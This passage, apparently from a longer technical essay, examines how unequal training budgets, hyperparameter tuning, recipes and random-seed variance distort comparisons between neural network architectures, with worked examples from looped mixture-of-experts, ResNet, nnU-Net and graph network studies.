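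Cache size also depends on how the attention layers store information. Zheng and colleagues designed a looped model that shares most of the cached information between passes. It needed about a twelfth of the cache of a plain looped model and 28.4% fewer training FLOPs, and it reached a lower loss. They report that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, has adopted similar sharing in its GLM-5.4 model. Zheng and colleagues' design also improved ordinary Transformers, so a fair test of looping has to give looped and ordinary models the same kind of cache.

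### SMELT's worked example

When a dense network reuses layers, a researcher can't match both FLOPs and parameters, because narrowing the network to offset the extra FLOPs also removes parameters. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models avoid this problem, since adding experts raises total parameters but barely changes FLOPs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this property to match a looped MoE to an unlooped one on FLOPs per token, total parameters and key-value cache. Their recipe, SMELT, runs the middle half of the layers twice.

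In their worked example, the baseline has 12 layers, and the looped model runs 6 of them twice, for a total of 18 layer runs. A layer's FLOPs grow with the square of its width, so to match the baseline's FLOPs with 50% more layer runs, the width must be multiplied by about √(12/18), which reduces it from 1,280 to 1,045. They chose 1,056, which by the same arithmetic leaves the FLOPs 2.1% too high (2.9% with the attention comparisons included).

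Narrowing the model shrinks each expert to about 68% of its former size, so keeping the total constant takes about 282 experts per layer instead of 192. The narrower models used 288, and the router still picks eight per token. With 18 layers instead of 12, the cache would also grow by 50%, so the 18-layer runs used smaller attention heads and let more query heads share each pair of key and value heads.

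| | Baseline | Looped model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 12 | 12 | none |
| Layers run | 12 | 18 | +50% |
| Width | 1,280 | 1,056 | −17.5% |
| Experts per layer | 192 | 288 | +50% |
| Active parameters, each counted once | 209 million | 142 million | −32% |
| Total parameters | 3.87 billion | 3.89 billion | +0.4% |
| Training FLOPs per token | 1.33 billion | 1.37 billion | +2.9% |
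| Key-value cache | | | +3.1% |

The looped model's loss was 1.8517, 1.2% lower than the baseline's 1.8735. The looped model still used 2.9% more FLOPs, but by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that should lower the loss by only about 0.2%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes and four levels of sparsity (the share of parameters not used to process a given token), with up to 54 billion total parameters. The looped model had the lower loss in all 16 pairs. Using the 12 sparser pairs, they fitted a separate scaling law to each design and calculated how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This corrects for the remaining mismatch, because the fit uses each model's measured FLOPs.

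| Training budget of the looped model | Compute saved at 85% sparsity | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10.0% (1–22) | 7.8% (3–15) | 6.8% (4–14) |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 18.0% (8–28) | 15.8% (10–25) | 14.7% (8–25) |

The brackets are 95% intervals. The headline range of 6.8–18.0% covers both budgets, and the intervals are wide enough that the true saving at the smaller budget could be 1% or 22%. The estimate of about 20–24% at 10²² FLOPs is extrapolated beyond the data, and two of its three intervals extend to zero.

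The looped model also scored higher on Core in 83 of 96 comparisons, and by more than its lower loss would predict. The comparisons come from 16 pairs of training runs, each measured at six lengths of training, so they are much weaker evidence than 96 independent comparisons would be.

### Does the gain come from looping?

Besides reusing layers, the looped model is narrower than its baseline, has more experts and differently shaped attention heads, and halves the output of each repeated sub-layer so that the two passes don't increase the magnitude of the token's vector too much. The 6.8–18.0% gain comes from all these changes together. That may not matter to someone choosing a model to train, but the claim that reusing layers helps needs more support.

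A looped network might do better only because it is narrower and runs more layers, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth of networks without loops. At 85% sparsity and their second-smallest size, they trained unlooped networks of 9, 12, 15 and 18 layers, rematching the budgets each time. The 12-layer network had the lowest loss of these, 1.9445, and the 18-layer network reached 1.9542. The looped network, which also runs 18 layers, reached 1.9257, so a narrower and deeper shape doesn't explain its gain.

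The effect of the extra experts is harder to separate from that of the loop. With the same total parameters, the looped network has 12 layers to fill instead of 18, so each layer has room for about 50% more experts, and the benefit may come from these larger sets. When a token passes through a layer a second time, the router can send it to different experts. At 97% sparsity, only two or three of the eight experts were the same on both passes. A repeated layer in a sparse MoE is therefore partly a new layer, which could explain why looping helped here but hurt in the dense networks of Schwethelm and colleagues.

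Two other results suggest that recovering the lost parameters is essential. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a looped MoE had a higher loss than an ordinary one when FLOPs and cache were matched but total parameters were not. Chen and colleagues matched total training compute and compared a looped MoE of 1.3 billion parameters with an unlooped one of 2.9 billion. With four passes, the looped model equalled the larger one on two reasoning benchmarks, averaging 36.5% against 36.4%. But it scored lower over all 14 benchmarks (46.7% against 50.2%) and on TriviaQA (27.1% against 39.8%), and it used 1.5 times the compute to answer.

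The ablations don't test the new head shape or the halved outputs separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied which layers loop, how deep the network is and how many passes it makes, but they adjusted width, experts and heads each time to stay on budget. They also didn't train the looped model's exact configuration, with 1,056 units of width and 288 experts, using a single pass. That run would use about a third fewer FLOPs, so it would not be a matched baseline, but it would show how much the second pass adds.

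The comparison at 0% sparsity is the least controlled. The baseline has eight experts per layer and uses all of them, while the looped model has 16 and uses eight, so the looped model has a router that chooses experts as well as a loop. It also uses up to 8% more FLOPs per token. The scaling-law fit excludes these pairs.

The results may also be noisy, because they trained each configuration only once. At 85% sparsity, the loss doesn't change smoothly as more layers are looped. It is 1.9413 with ten of the 12 layers looped and 1.9322 with all 12. If that difference of 0.009 is due to chance, chance could also account for about half of the 0.019 by which the recipe beat the baseline. They also chose the recipe as the best of 11 looped configurations at this size and sparsity but tried only four unlooped ones, so looping had more chances at a lucky run. They didn't use the other three sizes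 to choose the recipe, so those sizes are a fairer test, and the looped model had the lower loss at every sparsity level in all three.

Nobody outside the project can rerun the comparison exactly, because the models use a proprietary architecture, training system and dataset. The three budgets also leave out running time. A looped model makes its extra passes one after another, so it may be slower than a baseline with the same FLOPs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not match or report running times.

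## Unequal tuning and training recipes

Parameters, FLOPs and cache size describe a network or a single training run. They don't include the earlier runs used to find good settings, so two networks with identical budgets can differ greatly in how much tuning they received. Researchers try many settings for a new model but often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper.

A single training setting can decide a comparison. When Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-50's learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 and changed nothing else, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.24% to 79.85%. A new architecture that scored 79.7% would look clearly better than the first version but slightly worse than the second.

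### Re-tuned LSTMs

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is the re-test of language models that Lipton and Steinhardt described. It compared three recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward: the LSTM, which was the standard design; the Recurrent Highway Network, which updates its memory several times per token; and the NAS cell, which came from an automated search through thousands of designs. In previously published scores, both newer designs beat the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

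Melis and colleagues gave every design the same number of parameters and let an automatic tuner choose six or seven settings. These included the learning rate, the split of parameters between the vocabulary table and the recurrent layers, and several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. For one of the LSTMs the search took about 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexity on the test text (lower is better), and the first column shows the best earlier result for a network of similar size:

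| Design | Published | Re-tuned, 10 million parameters | Re-tuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM improved by 10.7 points, the NAS cell by 4.3 and the highway network by 3.2, which reversed their ranking. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained least because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

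The effect was even clearer on Wikitext-2, a corpus about twice as large. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 with the settings that suited Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. The highway network scored 75.6 and the NAS cell 69.8, so the LSTM ranked last or first depending on its settings. Earlier papers had usually reused Penn Treebank settings on this corpus.

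Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM at three depths and each rival at only one, which gave the LSTM more chances to do well. Even at its worst depth, the LSTM beat the highway network at both sizes, but at that depth it only tied with the NAS cell on Penn Treebank at 24 million parameters. On a third dataset, which the networks read character by character, the LSTM and the highway network performed equally well and the NAS cell did slightly worse. The results are good evidence that the newer designs had no real advantage, but weaker evidence that the LSTM is better than the NAS cell.

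### ResNet-50 with a modern recipe

Wightman and colleagues changed the whole training recipe for ResNet-50 rather than a few settings. The old recipe trained for 90 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and varied the images little beyond cropping and flipping them. The new recipes lower the learning rate smoothly, use a different optimizer and a larger batch, and distort the images heavily, partly by blending two photographs into one. They also use a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

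In this table, training compute is relative to the old recipe and follows from the number of epochs and the area of the training images:

| Recipe | Epochs | Width of training images | Training compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch library (old recipe) | 90 | 224 | 1 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

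The 76.1% is a better starting point than the original publication's 75.3%, because that network placed one downsampling step differently. Recipe A3 adds two points with little more than half the compute, so that gain must come from the recipe's ingredients. A1 adds another 2.3 points but takes about twelve times as much compute as A3. A paper that trains its new model with A1 and copies 76.1% for the baseline therefore gives the new model a better recipe and nearly seven times the training FLOPs, even if the two networks have identical FLOPs per image.

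Wightman and colleagues also applied A1, unchanged, to many later designs. The leads that these designs had held over ResNet-50 mostly shrank:

| Network | Earlier accuracy | Earlier lead over ResNet-50 | Accuracy with A1 | Lead with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | +0.6 | 80.0% | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | +1.5 | 80.5% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | +3.2 | 80.7% | +0.3 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 79.4% | +3.3 | 81.5% | +1.1 |
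| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.1% | +4.0 | 80.4% | 0.0 |

The last column probably understates the newer designs, since A1 was made for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B4 lost accuracy with it, falling from 82.9% to 81.6%. EfficientNet-B2 matches ResNet-50's accuracy with a quarter of the FLOPs, which still favors its design. But the earlier leads clearly mixed the effect of the architecture with the effect of the year it was trained.

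### Six medical datasets and a missing baseline

In medical image segmentation, nnU-Net, released in 2018, automatically configures a U-Net for each new dataset, so every paper could include a well-tuned baseline. But in *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee and colleagues list many papers that claimed to beat the U-Net without comparing their model with a well-tuned baseline.

The study tested 19 methods with five-fold cross-validation on six datasets: abdominal organs (BTCV and AMOS), the heart (ACDC), liver tumours (LiTS), brain tumours (BraTS) and kidney tumours (KiTS). Each method used its own automatic configuration if it had one, otherwise the published configuration for the most similar dataset, and otherwise the default. If training failed to converge, the learning rate was lowered until it did.

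Every run had to fit on one graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. This capped the memory but did not equalise it, and nothing capped the time:

| Method | Type | KiTS score | ACDC score | Memory (GB) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.04 | 91.54 | 7.7 | 9 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | Convolutional | 88.17 | 91.69 | 22.7 | 35 |
| MedNeXt L k5 | Convolutional | 87.74 | 92.62 | 18.0 | 233 |
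| CoTr | Transformer and convolution | 84.59 | 90.56 | 8.2 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR V2 | Transformer | 84.14 | 92.01 | 13.4 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.85 | 92.40 | 5.7 | 8 |

The original nnU-Net beat all four Transformer-based methods on five of the six datasets. SwinUNETR V2 and nnFormer did better on ACDC, but the paper's summary of its results does not mention this exception.

U-Mamba was the clearest case of a gain credited to the wrong component, because its improvement came from residual connections rather than Mamba layers. The Mamba layers helped most on KiTS, where they raised the score only from 85.98 to 86.22 or 86.34, depending on the version. On the other five datasets, the version that used them throughout the encoder scored lower than the network without them. Removing the layers also removes their parameters and FLOPs, so any difference in size put the baseline at a disadvantage.

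Data preprocessing also explained part of MedNeXt's lead over nnU-Net. MedNeXt was the best method on every dataset except KiTS, but its pipeline resamples each scan to the same resolution in all three directions, while nnU-Net's default for some datasets does not. With the same resampling, nnU-Net ResEnc L rose from 91.69 to 92.64 on ACDC, where the smaller of the two MedNeXt models scored 92.65. On BTCV, the change closed about half of the gap between nnU-Net ResEnc L and the smaller MedNeXt.

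The choice of software framework mattered even more. SwinUNETR scored 81.27 on KiTS in nnU-Net but 52.82 in Auto3DSeg, even though the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights.

nnU-Net's defaults may favor the U-Nets it was built for. Isensee and colleagues answer that a convolutional network was also the best method inside Auto3DSeg. This is weak evidence because they tested only three networks there, and the one Transformer beat one of the two convolutional networks on AMOS and BraTS. They also limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on datasets of modest size.

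#### Which datasets can separate methods

Isensee and colleagues then asked whether the datasets could reveal differences between methods. For each dataset, they divided the standard deviation of the methods' average scores by the typical standard deviation of one method's scores over the five test parts. If the ratio is below 1, scores vary more with the choice of test patients than with the choice of method.

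| Dataset | Scans | Ratio, all 19 methods | Ratio without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 360 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS | 489 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| ACDC | 200 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| LiTS | 131 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS | 1,251 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| BTCV | 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Isensee and colleagues recommend AMOS, KiTS and ACDC, but the last column supports only AMOS and, less strongly, KiTS. Most of the spread on ACDC came from two Auto3DSeg methods that scored about 83, while nearly all the others scored above 90. BraTS has the most scans but a low ratio, because almost every method scores about 91 on it. BTCV has only six scans in each test part. Yet several of the papers that Isensee and colleagues criticise drew at least half of their evidence from BTCV or BraTS.

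The ratio makes small differences look somewhat less reliable than they are, because its noise term includes variation shared by all the methods. Every method was tested on the same five parts of the data, and a part with many difficult patients lowers every score. Comparing two methods part by part cancels this shared variation. Isensee and colleagues also did not measure the spread over random seeds, which is a different quantity from the spread over parts.

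Other researchers have since extended this kind of re-test. *U-Bench* (2025) compares 100 U-Net variants. In its account of *nnU-Net Revisited*, convolutional U-Nets keep up if they are well configured and have sufficient training resources. *From Claims to Evidence* (2025) again compares convolutional, Transformer and Mamba designs in medical segmentation.

### Classic graph networks

Graph Transformers, which let every node of a graph attend to every other node, had overtaken older graph networks on most benchmarks. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, took three older networks (GCN, GIN and GatedGCN) and added six techniques common in Graph Transformers: edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, feed-forward layers and encodings of each node's position. They tuned whether to use each technique, and also searched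 three learning rates, five dropout rates and depths from 3 to 20 layers. The improved networks ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and first on eight. On the benchmarks with a fixed size rule, they kept to the usual budgets of about 100,000 or 500,000 parameters.

| Dataset | Network | Published score | With the six techniques | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER | GCN | 68.5% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
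| CLUSTER | GatedGCN | 73.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 as graphs | GatedGCN | 67.3% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| ogbg-ppa (protein networks) | GatedGCN | 75.3% | 82.6% | 80.2% |

Dropout belongs to the training recipe, but residual connections and feed-forward layers change the architecture, and edge features give the network information it lacked before, such as descriptions of the chemical bonds in a molecule, so this is more than re-tuning. When Luo and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time from GatedGCN on CIFAR-10, removing dropout lowered accuracy the most, by 6.8 points, while removing the feed-forward layers lowered it by only one point. On CLUSTER, the same network without residual connections fell to 16.7%, which is chance level for six classes. They showed that the Transformers' lead did not depend on global attention, since old designs with the same supporting parts could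 match the Transformers. In an earlier paper, *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024), the classic networks had needed less modification to classify single nodes. They ranked first on 17 of 18 datasets, and on one large group of graphs, slight changes to their settings made them highly competitive.

The 2025 comparison is weakest in its treatment of the rival models. Most of the Transformer scores come from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues say that they retrained the Transformers with the same search space, found no improvement on the published scores, and therefore kept those. Using the higher number favors the Transformers, but it does not show what a longer search would have found. Further tuning might have changed the result. Their table lists 2022 and 2023 scores for GraphGPS, a graph Transformer, and the later ones appear to come from a re-tuning by Tönshoff and colleagues. On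 PascalVOC-SP, a dataset of photographs turned into graphs, GraphGPS scored 0.375 in 2022 and 0.444 in 2023. The improved GatedGCN scored 0.426, so it beats GraphGPS as first published but loses to the re-tuned version.

Later work compares new models against the improved classics. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a new benchmark with fixed data splits and shared tuning scripts, includes them among its baselines. Fiorini and colleagues trained their sheaf networks under the protocol of Luo and colleagues. Over 1,890 runs, the six surrounding techniques explained more of the variation in scores than all the choices specific to sheaf networks combined. The way information spreads through the sheaf, one of the main inventions in this line of work, had a negligible effect overall.

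### Equal search budgets

Even if each architecture gets the same number of tuning trials, the ranking can still depend on that number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random hyperparameter trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional network on sentence sentiment classification. Logistic regression is expected to give the better result with fewer than 10 trials, but the convolutional network does better with more.

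They therefore recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. This applies the best-of-*n* statistic of *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* to the search for settings, and it needs no extra runs. Suppose a search has finished *B* random trials. Sort their scores from lowest to highest. The chance that the best of *n* random draws is the *j*-th score in the list is

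(*j*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*j* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ

and the expected best is the average of the scores weighted by these chances. With four trials that scored 70, 74, 78 and 80, one trial has an expected score of 75.5. For two trials the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 77.6.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which cannot raise the maximum. Counting only pairs of different trials changes the weights to 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 and gives an estimate of 78.3. The error can change which model appears better, as it did in a simulation with 25 trials per model. The average estimate there put a simple network ahead of an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was truly better. Tang and colleagues also found that the usual 95% bootstrap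 confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at 20 trials. Their corrected formula needs no extra trials, so there is no reason to use the older one. Both formulas assume independent random trials, so neither is valid for adaptive tuners like the one Melis and colleagues used.

Equal trial counts also hide differences in how long each trial takes. In the sentiment test, one trial took 39 seconds on a GPU for the convolutional network and 1.6 seconds on a CPU for logistic regression. Plotting results against time accounts for this difference. Dodge and colleagues did so for three ways of feeding words to a classifier and found that a different one did best at under two hours, at six hours to a day, and at ten days.

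Search ranges are harder to equalise. After years of use, people know roughly which learning rates suit an LSTM, so 50 trials for an LSTM mostly test good values, which may not be true for a new design. A new design can also add settings of its own. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) followed the tuning procedure of Melis and colleagues, but its tuner had two more settings to adjust for the new model than for the LSTM. Extra settings give a design more ways to fit the task but make a search of fixed length less thorough, and nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. Isensee and colleagues argue that adjusting methods by hand is error-prone even with equal budgets, so they want new methods to come with automatic configuration.

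### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

Even ten trials are too many for the largest models, so researchers tune small versions and extrapolate. The extrapolation rule can favour one design. Ma and colleagues build on the *maximal update parametrization* (μP), a set of rules that Yang and Hu proposed in 2021 for rescaling weights and learning rates as a network gets wider.

Ma and colleagues start with a wide network built by copying every hidden unit of a small network *k* times. Each unit in the next layer then receives every input *k* times, so dividing its weights by *k* restores the original sum, and the wide network computes the same function as the small one. They prove that the two networks keep computing the same function throughout training if the learning rates are also adjusted. With plain gradient descent, the input layer's rate must be multiplied by *k* and the output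 layer's divided by *k*, while the hidden layers' rates stay the same. With Adam, the hidden and output layers' rates must be divided by *k*, while the input layer's rate stays the same.

With Adam, the rule lowers the learning rate for wider hidden layers because the optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient. A unit with twice as many incoming weights adds up twice as many of these changes, so its output moves about twice as far. A researcher who doubles the width of an Adam-trained baseline to match another model's size, but keeps the same learning rate, therefore trains its hidden layers at twice the rate the rule prescribes.

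μP reduces the cost of a fair search, since both designs can get their trials at a small width. It does not cover everything a larger network needs. The work of Ma and colleagues concerns width and leaves depth aside, and the best amount of image distortion and similar regularisation can also change with size. Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-152 from 81.8% to 82.4% just by strengthening the regularisation in a recipe made for ResNet-50. And no rule of this kind translates good settings from one architecture to another.

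### One recipe or two

Researchers disagree about whether two designs should share a recipe. Supporters argue that sharing leaves the architecture as the only difference, so no one can tune the new model harder than the old one. Critics respond that every recipe was made for some design, so a shared recipe can favor that design. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S under ResNet-50's recipe and lost under DeiT-S's. Separate recipes remove this bias but give an advantage to the side that searches longer. A third option is to run the same search separately for each design. *LSTM* (2015) did this for a standard LSTM and eight variants, each different in one respect, with a random search for every combination of variant and dataset.

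Which procedure is right depends on the claim:

| Procedure | Claim it can support | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both designs under the baseline's recipe | The new design improves an existing pipeline with no further work | Towards the baseline |
| Both under the new design's recipe | The baseline is at least as good, if it wins | Towards the new design |
| Separate searches with equal budgets | The new design is better for someone who can afford that search | Towards designs with well-known search ranges |
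| Best published result for each | One trained model is the better one available now | Towards whichever had more work |

A new design's win over the baseline is much stronger evidence when both are trained with the baseline's own recipe, because that recipe favors the baseline. For the same reason, a loss under that recipe shows little. Dodge and colleagues state the same rule for search budgets. If the model with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not overturn the result, but if the model with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason.

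When compute allows, it is best to train both designs under both recipes and report all four scores, as Wightman and colleagues did. If one design wins under both, the recipe does not explain its lead. The result can also depend on the test set. In their comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, the winner on the standard ImageNet test images changed with the recipe, but DeiT-S led on ImageNet-V2 under both, by 0.2 points with ResNet-50's recipe and by 1.3 with its own.

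### Whether the search counts as compute

A hyperparameter search can use far more compute than the final training run. If each of Melis and colleagues' 1,500 trials were a full training run, the search would have used 1,500 times the FLOPs of training the final model. They estimate that a simple grid with five values for each of six settings would have needed nearly 8,000 trials to come within 3.0 points of the tuner's best perplexity, but such a grid has 15,625 combinations. Dodge and colleagues calculated that someone tuning BiDAF, a question-answering network, by random search would need about 55 trials and 18 GPU-days to expect to match the accuracy reported in the BiDAF paper, which did not mention a search.

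Someone who will apply a design to new data should count the tuning it needs, because they will have to do that tuning themselves. The LSTM with borrowed settings on Wikitext-2 shows what happens when this step is skipped. Counting tuning also favors designs that need little adjustment. On one fifth of the KiTS data, Auto3DSeg's SegResNet needed manual changes and 247 GPU-hours to reach 87.77, while nnU-Net ResEnc M reached 87.91 in 11 hours with its automatic settings.

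When the claim is about the design itself, the compute spent searching for a training recipe is better left out of the FLOPs, because the recipe can be reused. Once Wightman and colleagues had published theirs, anyone could train ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy in a single run. Counting the full search would also bias the comparison against new designs, since the years of experience behind older ones would go uncounted. Melis and colleagues suggest "leagues" with a fixed compute budget for each model, which would at least make the tuning effort explicit.

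It is more practical to report the FLOPs of the final training run separately from the number of tuning trials and the compute they used. Few papers report the trials. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported how many trials it took to find them and only 8% reported the ranges they searched.

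## Random seeds and the smallest gain a study can detect

Even with equal budgets and equal tuning, a new design that beats its baseline by less than the spread between seeds may be no better. The smallest gain a study can detect depends on this spread and on how many runs the researchers can do.

### What a seed changes

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order, separately and together. They trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, five models per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both weights and order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Varying either one alone seems to produce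 most of the spread, so fixing the data order while varying the initial weights hardly makes the runs more alike.

The finite size of the test set causes a different error. A network that would get 70% of all possible questions right will score a little above or below that on any particular set. For a score *p* on *m* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). One model that Kim and colleagues trained scored 69.7% on SciQ, a test of 1,000 science questions, which gives a standard error of 1.45 points. More seeds don't remove this error, because every run answers the same questions. Adding questions reduces it but doesn't remove the effect of a lucky initialisation, so error bars based only on the number of questions show how precisely a paper measured one network, but not how a second training run would have scored.

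### How large the spread is

The spread varies widely between studies, and three others illustrate the range. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) tests a language model that rotates parts of each token's vector. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) separates remembering the text from predicting the next token. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rows of weight matrices at right angles to one another.

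| Study | Parameters (millions) | Training text | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 | 0.2 billion tokens, seen 16 times | 5 | 0.0082 |
| Abu Ayyash | 123 | 0.14 billion tokens, seen 7 times | 3 | 0.0059 |
| Monea and colleagues | 131 | 10 billion tokens | 3 | about 0.003 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360 | 14 billion tokens | 3 | 0.0009 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360 | 55 billion tokens | 3 | 0.0007 |

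The third figure follows from the published test statistics. The spread is smaller in the studies with more text, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the text is the cause. Parameter count is a poor guide to the spread, which differs by a factor of nine between the models with 300 and 360 million parameters.

The spread between seeds also depends on the test. Three of Hu and colleagues' runs, identical except for the seed, differed by at most 0.0015 on C4, the web text they were trained on. They differed by 0.007–0.009 on two other collections of mostly web text, and by 0.059–0.106 on code, proofs and scientific papers. C4 excludes every page that contains a curly bracket, so the models had seen little code or mathematical markup. An architecture's lead could therefore be detectable on one of these tests but not on another.

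A handful of runs also gives only a rough estimate of the spread. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. For Kim and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.0082, the interval is about 0.005 to 0.024.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train *n* models of each design, and the loss varies between runs with standard deviation σ. The average loss over *n* runs then has standard deviation σ/√*n*, and the difference between the two designs' averages has standard deviation σ√(2/*n*). In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the measured difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96σ√(2/*n*).

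If the true gap δ were exactly at this threshold, the measured gap would fall short of it half the time. To detect the gap in 80% of studies (80% *power*), the true gap has to be another 0.84 times that amount above the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs for each design:

*n* ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

The table applies the rule to the spread that Kim and colleagues measured and to a spread of 0.001, which is typical of Hu and colleagues' models on C4. It rounds the number of runs up and lists at least two, since spread can't be estimated from a single run.

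| Gap in loss | Runs per design, σ = 0.0082 | Runs per design, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 43 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 264 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 1,056 | 16 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. This rule treats σ as known. When there are only a few runs, researchers need somewhat more because they have to estimate σ from those same runs. An exact calculation gives 12 runs instead of 11 for a gap of 0.01, and 4 instead of 3 for a gap of 0.02. Uncertainty about the true σ changes the number far more. If σ is anywhere between 0.005 and 0.024, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes between 4 and about 90 runs of each design.

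The spread in accuracy across Wightman and colleagues' hundred ResNet-50 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. By the same rule, detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take about 16 runs of each network.

Many papers train each design once. At σ = 0.0082, two runs of the same model differ by more than 0.01 about 39% of the time, so a gap of 0.01 between single runs is almost no evidence that one design is better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained their looped mixture-of-experts model and its matched baseline once each and found a gap of 0.022. That gap is about 15 times the typical difference between two runs if σ was 0.001, but less than twice the typical difference if σ was 0.0082. They couldn't tell which value applied from one run of each model.

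### How one seed misled a comparison

The model in *Three-Phase Transformer* divides each token's vector into *N* equal parts and rotates each part by learned angles. The name refers to the version with three parts. Abu Ayyash compared *N* = 3 with *N* = 1 at 123 million parameters, using seed 42 for both, and *N* = 3 had the lower perplexity at all 30 checks during training. At 5.5 million parameters *N* = 1 had won, so the reversal looked like an effect of scale. Abu Ayyash then trained both versions with two more seeds:

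| Seed | Perplexity, *N* = 3 | Perplexity, *N* = 1 | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | *N* = 3 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | *N* = 1 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | *N* = 1 |
| Average | 16.17 | 16.09 | *N* = 1 |

Of the three seeds, seed 42 gave the best result for *N* = 3 and the worst for *N* = 1. Averaged over the seeds, *N* = 1 was ahead by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09, so the two versions are indistinguishable. Detecting a true gap of 0.08 would take about 20 runs of each. The 30 checks in a row all came from the same two runs, so they were not independent confirmations.

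A seed only sets the starting point for the random number generator, and it is hard to predict how well a network trained from that point will perform. Seed 42 has no general advantage, and it gave the worst result in a five-seed test of the *N* = 3 version at 5.5 million parameters.

The paper's main result is less vulnerable to seed noise. Again with seed 42 for both, the three-phase model scored 16.06, which is 7.2% lower than the ordinary Transformer's 17.31. Averaging the three-phase model over its three seeds reduces the gain to 6.6%. Abu Ayyash trained the ordinary Transformer only once, but the remaining gap is about 12 times the standard deviation of the three-phase runs, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it.

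### Pairing runs by seed

In a *paired* design, researchers train both architectures with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. This takes 7.85 *s*²/δ² pairs, where *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. If the two architectures' results are unrelated, *s*² equals 2σ² and the answer is the same as before. Pairing saves runs only when a seed that helps one architecture also tends to help the other.

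These studies show little sign that results from the same seed are correlated. In the three-phase comparison, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.161, more than the 0.125 expected from unrelated results, but three pairs are too few to conclude much. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of game-playing agent on the same 30 seeds. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so unrelated results would give differences with a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The paper's sample sizes imply that the standard deviation of the differences was about 11.6 points.

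Pairing also has a drawback when there are few seeds. With three runs of each design, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way in a paired analysis and 2.78 in an unpaired one. Using the same test questions for both designs is more useful than using the same seeds, because a question that is hard for one network is often hard for the other.

### Testing many changes

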